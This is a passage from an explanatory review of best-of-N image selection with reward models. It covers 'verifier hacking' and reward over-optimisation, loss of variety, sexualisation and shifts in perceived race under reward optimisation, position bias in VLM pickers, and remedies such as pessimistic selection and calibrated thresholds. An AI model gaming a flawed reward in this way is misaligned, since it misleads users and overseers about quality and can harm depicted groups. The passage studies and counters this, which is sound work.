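The full method combines normalised scores from ImageReward and PickScore, in some cases with a penalty when the two disagree. Averaged over the benchmark, PickScore alone ranked 76.4 per cent of good-bad pairs correctly. Contrasting prompts from a language model raised this to 78.0 per cent, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from combining the models. Random contrasting prompts reduced the figure to 64.1 per cent. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature and the penalty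 on the same benchmark.

The method can also fail on individual prompts. For one automobile prompt, PickScore ranked every pair correctly and ImageReward 94 per cent of them, but TextNorm ranked only 8 per cent correctly. Again, this figure may be based on very few images.

### Verifier hacking and the loss of variety

Ma, Tong and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for selection that overfits the biases of the model used to pick the images. They first saw it with SiT-XL, which generates images from one of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet photo collection instead of a written prompt. From each batch, they kept the image that scored highest for the requested class on a classifier built on CLIP or DINO, another image-recognition network.

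As the batch grew, the Inception Score kept rising, meaning that a separate classifier recognised the images more and more confidently. But beyond a certain batch size, the Fréchet Inception Distance got worse. The conflict arose because precision (the share of generated images that resemble real photographs) rose while recall (the share of the real photographs' variety that the generated images cover) fell.

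Individual images therefore became more realistic while the set became more uniform. If a classifier is most confident about huskies seen from the front, the image selected from a large batch for "Siberian husky" will usually show one from the front. This loss of variety may not bother someone who wants a single picture, but it matters more to someone who needs a hundred different huskies or uses the selected images as training data.

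The loss arises because the picker scores each image separately and ignores how much variety it adds to the set. When Ma, Tong and colleagues instead chose images by how much each improved the whole set's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the FID kept improving with more search. This test used the same measure to select and evaluate the images, so it shows only that more search doesn't have to make the set worse.

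With FLUX.1-dev and written prompts, verifier hacking appeared as a trade-off between scores. The table shows the average scores of single images and of the best of 96 on DrawBench:

| Picker | Aesthetics score | CLIP score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 |
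| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 |

Selecting by aesthetics lowered the CLIP score by about 3 per cent, and selecting by CLIP lowered the aesthetics score by about 2 per cent. ImageReward and the ensemble lowered neither. Gemini's overall grades rose with all four pickers, so the losses were too small to lower those grades.

The aesthetics predictor did more damage on T2I-CompBench, where automatic checks measure whether an image matches its prompt. Compared with no selection, choosing among 64 images with it lowered the score for textures from 0.63 to 0.58 and the score for complex prompts from 0.36 to 0.35. ImageReward raised the scores in all six categories. The texture score fell because the aesthetics predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalise a metal chair when the user asked for a wooden one.

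Ma, Tong and colleagues also report how Gemini's grades changed with the amount of search, using the ensemble as the picker:

| Candidates | FLUX, accuracy to prompt | FLUX, visual quality | FLUX, overall | PixArt-Σ, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 89.4 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| 16 | 92.0 | 93.8 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| 64 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 87.6 |

This is better evidence about batch size than the example images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, because it covers 200 prompts and the judge, Gemini, did not help pick the images. It shows no overall decline up to 64 images. FLUX's visual quality drops by 0.2 points between 16 and 64 images, which could easily be chance. The result may not hold for a single reward model, because an image must do well on several scores to win under the ensemble. Gemini may also overlook faults that people would notice.

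### Failures in repeated rounds

Ma and colleagues' repeated selection procedure, Chain-of-Human-Preference, produced visibly worse images with some reward models. Using PickScore led to oversaturated colours and parts of the picture that did not fit the prompt. Using ImageReward and HPSv2 produced some impressive images, but the results were unstable.

Repeated rounds of selection could plausibly exaggerate a reward model's bias towards strong colours, because each round starts from the image chosen in the previous round and can produce even more saturated images.

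However, the evidence that this happened is weak, because Ma and colleagues describe these faults from example images and do not compare early rounds with late ones. The generator was also chosen using PickScore, so the strong colours may come from its usual style, and a single image from it would then look much the same.

### Sexualised images and changes of perceived race

A reward model can also favour features of people that have nothing to do with image quality. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this by using ReNO to optimise the starting noise of three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

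In the first experiment, the prompts described ordinary scenes, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 points for images of men. The amount of bare skin also increased, 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The examples include unprompted undressing, sexualised poses and nudity.

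The second experiment used prompts that left race and gender open, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". Abdel Magid and colleagues first found starting noises that gave a person of a particular race and gender, then optimised the noise and classified the person again. The table shows how often the classification changed to White:

| Score optimised | Black at the start | Asian at the start | Latino at the start |
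|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Fine detail only (control) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

The control rewards fine detail and involves no human preferences, so it roughly shows how many changes would occur anyway. Optimising for HPSv2 or ImageReward produces far more changes than the control. PickScore, the worst model for sexualisation, produces no more than the control for people who began as Black or Latino. Optimising for ImageReward also changed the perceived gender from female to male in more than 39 per cent of cases. The classifier compares CLIP's description of each image with averages from portraits of real people, so individual classifications may be wrong, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

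These percentages do not apply to best-of-N. ReNO uses the reward model's gradient to adjust thousands of noise values, and can reach combinations that random seeds would almost never produce. It can also turn a picture of a Black doctor into one of a White doctor, whereas best-of-N can pass over the first picture only if another in the batch scores higher.

A further experiment, by Abdel Magid and colleagues, is closer to selection because it scores existing images without changing them. It uses matched images that differ mainly in perceived race or gender, though details such as earrings and backgrounds sometimes differ too. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for the gender that is more common in that job in US employment statistics.

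Such a bias could greatly change who appears in selected images. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fifth of the doctors a generator depicts are Black, and the reward model scores them half a standard deviation lower on average than equally good pictures of other doctors. The selected image would show a Black doctor only about 9 per cent of the time with 16 images, and about 7 per cent with 64. Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that best-of-N applies a demographically skewed filter. This follows from the scores, but their main experiments don't measure the effect in batches from a generator.

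### A weak picker on culturally situated prompts

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, does measure the result of actual choices, including whether they increase stereotypes. The audit covers 300 prompts from ten countries, such as one for a Chilean family lunch with homemade pastel de choclo. Each prompt has three or four existing images, which people had already rated for how well they matched the prompt and whether they contained stereotypes. Each VLM picked one image, and Seo compared its rating with the average for the same set:

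| Picker | Average rating, 0 to 1 | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion parameters | 0.659 | −0.073 |
| Random choice | 0.730 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 0.770 | +0.039 |
| CLIP | 0.799 | +0.069 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.827 | +0.097 |
| Perfect picker | 0.929 | +0.199 |

The 4-billion-parameter model achieved only a fifth of the perfect picker's gain, mainly because it favoured whichever image came first. It chose the first image in 49 per cent of calls, whereas an unbiased picker would have chosen it in 28 per cent. For the Chilean lunch, it picked the first image in all three orders that Seo tried, so the user would have received an image rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

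A majority vote over three orders raised the gain to 0.065. On the 40 per cent of prompts where all three orders led to the same choice, the gain was 0.141, and on the rest the choices were slightly worse than random. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost no position bias, and its choices were better than random even when the orders disagreed, so discarding those choices would have lost useful selections.

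The smallest model's result shows that selection can make images worse even without a large batch. The order of the candidates may explain the loss. Seo's standard order usually put the same generator first, and the smallest model nearly always chose one of the first two images. If the generators in those positions tended to be worse for these prompts, position bias alone would make the result worse than random selection. In a batch from one generator, where order is unrelated to quality, the same bias would leave most of the images unused but would not lower average quality.

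Selection raised stereotype ratings slightly. The average rating was 0.125 with random choice, 0.023 higher with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.026 higher with CLIP. The model's increase was no longer statistically clear after Seo corrected for testing three kinds of error, and a smaller version of CLIP caused almost no increase. Most of the model's increase came from choosing more images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the generator with the highest stereotype ratings. Selection within one generator couldn't raise ratings this way.

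These results show that a picker can help little, or even do harm, when its ranking is poor from the start. They are not evidence of over-optimisation in the strict sense, because Seo did not vary the number of candidates.

### Why training can do more damage than selection

Selection can't create a flaw that the generator never produces. If a share q of the generator's images for a prompt has some flaw, the winner has it with probability at most

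1 − (1 − q)^N

This is the formula for a perfect picker's success rate, applied here to the worst possible picker, which chooses a flawed image whenever the batch contains one.

| Share of images with the flaw | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 20% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The limit protects users well against rare flaws in small batches. If a generator makes one unrequested nude image in 1,000 for an ordinary prompt, no picker can return such an image more than 1.6 per cent of the time at N = 16. It gives almost no protection against common flaws such as oversaturated colours or the wrong number of objects.

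Unlike selection, training on a reward changes how often the generator produces each kind of image, so a flaw that starts out rare can become normal if the reward favours it. Ma, Tong and colleagues cite earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found that heavy fine-tuning on an aesthetics or CLIP reward can make a generator collapse to a single kind of high-scoring image. Even a user who generates only one image gets the damaged result. With selection, the user can change the result immediately by using a smaller batch or a different picker.

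Kim and colleagues tried selection, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same reward models and the same original generator. For fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained the generator on the ten with the highest scores. With TextNorm as the reward, people chose the fine-tuned generator's images as the better match to the prompt about twice as often as they chose the alternatives' images, and image quality was similar or slightly better. Reinforcement learning improved the match with the prompt even more but reduced image quality.

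Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the labels they used to tune TextNorm mostly reflected how well images matched their prompts. The formula also cancels any bonus for beauty, which may have contributed. The researchers stopped training when the number of images outscoring the original generator's first reached its maximum, so quality fell even without extreme overtraining. However, the test used only 30 prompts and an old generator, and it did not compare the methods at the same distance from the original generator.

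Selection avoids the collapse that training can cause because, as Ma, Tong and colleagues argue, selected images stay within what the generator has learned to produce. But the generator's ordinary output can include many bad images, and a flawed reward model can select them. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, annotators labelled 58 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images bad.

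## Selecting less greedily and checking the winner

The simplest protection against over-optimisation is a smaller batch, ideally with its maximum size chosen using labelled outputs, as Gui and colleagues do. But a smaller batch contains fewer excellent images. Other remedies keep the large batch and change how the program scores the images, how it chooses among them, or whether it releases the winner.

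### Drawing an image at random, weighted by score

Soft best-of-N doesn't always take the top image. It picks image i with a probability proportional to

e^(rᵢ/T)

where rᵢ is the image's score and T, the temperature, sets how much the scores matter. The table shows the probabilities for a batch of four images:

| Temperature | Score 10.9 | Score 11.6 | Score 9.8 | Score 11.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
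| 0.2 | 3% | 86% | almost 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 43% | 7% | 29% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 20% | 26% |

The rule becomes plain best-of-N near T = 0 and picks an image essentially at random when the temperature is very high. Unlike best-of-N, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a temperature that suits HPSv3 may not suit PickScore.

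Soft selection gives up a lot of quality when the reward model is sound. If scores are normally distributed and T equals their standard deviation, the chosen image's average score approaches 1 standard deviation above the mean as the batch grows. Plain best-of-4 reaches 1.03, so soft selection from 64 images at this temperature would do slightly worse than taking the best of four.

### Tuning the rule on labelled outputs

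In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the right temperature or batch size. It needs a sample of outputs with both the reward model's score and a measure of true quality, which may come from a slower, better judge. HedgeTune converts the reward model's scores to quantiles and searches for the setting at which more optimisation stops helping. For soft selection, this is the temperature at which score and true quality no longer correlate among the selected outputs. For best-of-N, it is the batch size at which the winner's expected true quality, V(N), peaks.

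HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as the setting changes. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the only good images are those with scores between the 60th and 80th percentiles and those with scores in the top 0.5 per cent. The winner is then good 31 per cent of the time at N = 3, 10 per cent at N = 17 and 39 per cent at N = 100. HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point here, so it is safer to look at the whole curve.

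Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs plain best-of-N with that many outputs. At μ = 15, the average batch has 16 outputs, and most batches have between 12 and 20. Its appeal is theoretical. Among all methods that reach a given average score quantile, exponential reweighting stays closest to the generator's own outputs, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 of that minimum divergence and has only one setting to tune. It offers no special protection against a faulty reward model. In the experiments, the true quality of its selected outputs rose and fell much as it did with best-of-N.

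Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit of tuning on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the reward model wrong only for the top 5 per cent of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. When choosing from about 50 or more answers, soft selection with the best temperature gave about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-N with the same number of answers. That comparison favours soft selection, because using fewer answers could also have avoided much of the loss in plain best-of-N.

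### The pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues replace the exponential weights with linear ones. Each image gets the weight

wᵢ = max((rᵢ − λ)/β, 0)

where β sets how cautious the rule is, and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the weights average 1. For the four scores above and β = 1, λ is 9.9. The image that scores 9.8 is then out, and the others have probabilities of 25, 42.5 and 32.5 per cent. At β = 0.25, the cut-off rises to 10.9, leaving the top two with 70 and 30 per cent.

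The difference matters most for extreme scores. Raising one image's score from 15 to 20 multiplies its weight by 148 under soft selection at T = 1. Under the linear rule with λ = 9.9, the same increase only about doubles the weight, so an inflated score gives an image much less of an advantage.

The full procedure uses a first batch of N outputs to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each output with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more output without checking it. It can therefore need slightly more than twice as many outputs as best-of-N.

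In return, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that doesn't grow with the batch. With ε for the reward model's typical error and C for how rare good outputs are, a large enough batch falls short of an ideal picker by at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The best choice of β makes the shortfall proportional to ε√C, and no other method can guarantee a better rate. Even with the ideal batch size, best-of-N guarantees only a shortfall that shrinks like ε^(2/3). For an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants and C, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the pessimistic rule. However, if no good output is extremely rare, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves nearly the same rate as the pessimistic rule. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, which are usually unknown.

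The pessimistic rule's accuracy did not fall on the school mathematics problems where best-of-N's accuracy eventually did. Under the guarantee, quality can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

The earlier example of a garish glow shows how the rules can compare. Suppose that the glowing images, again one in 100, score 5 standard deviations above the average. The figures for soft and pessimistic selection are approximate:

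| Rule | Chance that a glowing image wins | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 47% | 0.14 |
| Soft best of 64, T = 1 | 30% | 0.03 |
| Pessimistic rule with batches of 64, β = 0.7 | 8% | 0.39 |
| Best of 4 | 4% | 0.46 |
| Best of 13 | 12% | 0.61 |

Soft selection does worse than plain best-of-64 here. It still often picks the glowing image, and it loses much of the gain when the batch has no glowing image. No temperature raises its result much above 0.14. The pessimistic rule helps a great deal, but a small batch does better and needs far fewer images. This example covers only one invented fault, and a less extreme score would favour soft selection more. But it shows that a less greedy rule should have to beat the best smaller batch, not just plain best-of-N at the same N.

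### Adapting the rule to each prompt

A cautious rule wastes good scores when the reward model is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that the pessimistic rule stopped improving early as batches grew, while plain and soft best-of-N kept going and eventually lost quality. Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between soft and pessimistic selection for each prompt. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, it gives an output with score r the weight

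(1 + (α − 1) r/T)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft selection. At α = 2, it is linear.

The method sets α from the highest scores in the batch. For 16 images, it takes the top four and compares their distances from the maximum score with that of the fifth. If the top five scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, the distances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The average logarithm of the ratios 0.25/0.05, 0.25/0.10, 0.25/0.15 and 0.25/0.20 is κ = 0.81. Then

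α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

With κ₀ = 0.1, one of the values Hsu and colleagues use, α is 1.89, which is close to the pessimistic rule. If the top five scores were 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, κ would be 0.04 and α would be about 1.3.

In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 answers per question, Best-of-Tails generally reached higher true quality than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline of best-of-N. But Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is noisy for batches below about 50, which includes most image batches. Scores alone also can't show whether outputs clustered near the maximum are excellent or overrated. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted where selection would fail.

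Khalaf et al., Huang et al. and Hsu et al. all ran their experiments on language models. The rules need only a batch and its scores, so they would work with images too, but the measured gains may not carry over.

### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to still pick the highest-scoring image but improve the score. The program can score each image with several reward models, then average the ranks, or average the scores after putting them on a common scale. Combining models helped both the rank-averaging ensemble of Ma, Tong and colleagues and TextNorm, which uses two models.

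Averaging helps only with errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, so its error variance is three times the variance of quality. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, averaging K models leaves an error variance of

3 × (c + (1 − c)/K)

The table gives the expected gain in true quality from the best of 16, in standard deviations:

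| Number of models | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.12 |

Image reward models probably share many errors, because several build on CLIP and some share training data. Even models with different networks can learn the same bias from people's choices. HPSv2 and ImageReward both learned to favour images of White people this way, and averaging their scores would not remove that bias.

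An ensemble also misses some good images. If only one model can recognise a correct layout, the other models' scores may outweigh its score. For prompts about position, a single strong VLM may therefore select better images than an ensemble that averages its scores with those of two weaker models.

### Larger reward models

Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that reward models should be much larger. They trained VLMs with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images for the same prompt. The score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether one image is better than the other. The input includes instructions on what to compare, and the models are also trained on written reasons for the answers.

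The results support using larger reward models. Human evaluators checked whether images for 240 prompts contained the key elements. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 out of 100 without a reward model. With a search that keeps the most promising partial images, it scored 75.1 using the smallest reward model and 80.5 using the largest. RL post-training with the largest reward model raised the score to 84.8. Choosing from a batch of finished images might gain more or less than this search, which isn't plain best-of-N and used a simpler version of the reward model that scores each image separately.

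Wu and colleagues also claim to "resolve the persistent challenge of 'reward hacking'", their term for over-optimisation. Their main evidence is that rewards varied more during training with the 26-billion-parameter model than with smaller ones. They take this as a sign that the generator was still exploring and had not collapsed into a narrow set of high-scoring images.

That doesn't show the problem is solved. Varied scores can still be wrong, and a larger model may simply spread its scores more widely. People rated the final images higher, but their ratings don't show whether quality would fall with more training or a larger batch. The ratings cover only how well images match their prompts, and Wu and colleagues leave beauty to future work.

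A large reward model also takes longer per image, which can cancel its advantage when time is limited, as in the equal-time tests by Rawal and colleagues.

### Why an error rate changes after selection

A program can withhold the winner when its score is too low, instead of always returning it. If developers set the threshold by scoring many random images, having a judge check them, and finding the score above which few are wrong, the error rate they measure doesn't hold for the images that users receive after selection.

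Suppose a picker passes 90 per cent of correct images and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Half of the prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of images correct, and half are hard, with 10 per cent correct. The program generates up to 16 images and releases the first that passes:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images that pass | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Share of those that are wrong | 1.2% | 50% | 10% |
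| Prompts that get an image within 16 tries | almost 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Share of released images that are wrong | 1.2% | 50% | 25% |

One in four released images is wrong, although the test suggested that the threshold would keep this to one in ten. The picker makes the same mistakes as before, but with 16 tries, hard prompts supply almost half of the released images. They supplied few of the passing images in the test.

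Selection can also change which image a given prompt gets, because best-of-N releases the highest-scoring image instead of the first that passes. This lowers the error rate if the highest scores are reliable, but raises it if the reward model gives its highest scores to flawed images.

### Setting the threshold on released images

In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by running the whole selection procedure on a separate set of prompts. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers a question about each requirement in the prompt, such as an object's colour or number, and the procedure uses its answers to choose which image to release. A second VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges the released image in the same way. The loss is 1 minus the geometric mean of the second VLM's probabilities for the right answers, so one badly missed requirement raises the loss sharply.

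For each possible threshold, the method, called SHIP, calculates

average loss of released images + √(log(1/δ′) / (2n))

where n is the number of released images and δ′ is the accepted chance of error for that threshold. The second term is a safety margin. SHIP chooses the most permissive threshold for which the total stays within a set limit, here 0.30. To get 90 per cent confidence with 201 thresholds, δ′ is 0.1/201. With 156 released images, the margin is then about 0.16, so the measured loss must be no more than about 0.14.

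The procedure guarantees, with 90 per cent confidence, that the average loss of released images stays within the limit. This holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, the program uses exactly the same procedure, and the list of thresholds was fixed beforehand. The guarantee covers the average loss as measured by the judge, not the share of images that people would call wrong.

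Yin and colleagues tested this with up to 16 FLUX.1-dev images for each of 400 GenEval2 prompts, after setting the thresholds on another 400:

| What the program releases | Images used to set the threshold | Prompts that get an image | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image to pass | All 16 per prompt | 57.3% | 0.310 |
| First image to pass | One per prompt | 47.3% | 0.196 |
| First image to pass | Released images (SHIP) | 43.8% | 0.162 |
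| Best of 16, if it passes | All 16 per prompt | 57.3% | 0.225 |
| Best of 16, if it passes | Released images (SHIP) | 49.5% | 0.166 |

The first method treats the 16 related images for each prompt as independent, which makes its safety margin far too small. Correcting this simpler mistake by using one image per prompt lowers the loss from 0.310 to 0.196, which accounts for much of the fall to 0.162. For plain best-of-16, even the faulty threshold kept the loss well below 0.30. Harder prompts had more weight among the released images, but choosing the highest-scoring image nearly offset this.

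These figures use a smaller margin that doesn't provide the full guarantee. With the full margin, releasing the first image to pass gave an average loss of 0.148 over 200 random divisions of the prompts, and the loss never exceeded 0.30, but only 39.1 per cent of prompts got an image.

People also found fewer faults with SHIP. When the program released the first image to pass, 28 per cent of images missed at least one requirement, compared with 38 per cent under the first method. The judge may still be too lenient, because it belongs to the same family as the picker and Bhatnagar found that VLM judges often accept the mistakes of VLM pickers.

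The main drawback is that many users get no image, especially those with hard prompts. Among prompts with nine or ten requirements, only 5 per cent got an image, and the average loss was still 0.398. The method also failed with ordinary reward models. No threshold met the limit when ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore or CLIP was the picker. One likely reason is that their scores are not comparable across prompts.

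### Letting a person choose from a shortlist

If a person is available, the program can show them the top few images and let them choose. Suppose a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 shortlists four of 16 images, and the person always picks the best of the four. Under the normal model, the chosen image is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Selecting with the reward model alone would gain 0.88, and having the person choose from four random images would gain 1.03. A rare fault also does less harm, because the person can reject a glowing image if another on the shortlist is good.

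How well a shortlist works depends on the scorer that makes it. Yin and colleagues used a scorer that needs little compute to choose two of four images before their detailed check, which halved the number of questions. With VQAScore as the scorer, 38.8 per cent of prompts still got an image, compared with 40.3 per cent when all four images were checked in detail. With CLIP, only 32.0 per cent did. A shortlist can also keep a reward model's bias, for example by leaving out most images of Black doctors before the user sees any.

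A person who spends five seconds on each image needs 20 seconds to check a shortlist of four, compared with 80 seconds for all 16. Twenty seconds is reasonable for someone who wants one good picture, but at that rate, choosing images for 10,000 prompts would take about 56 hours. A shortlist also doesn't help when the batch has no correct image, which often happened with Bhatnagar's prompts about position.
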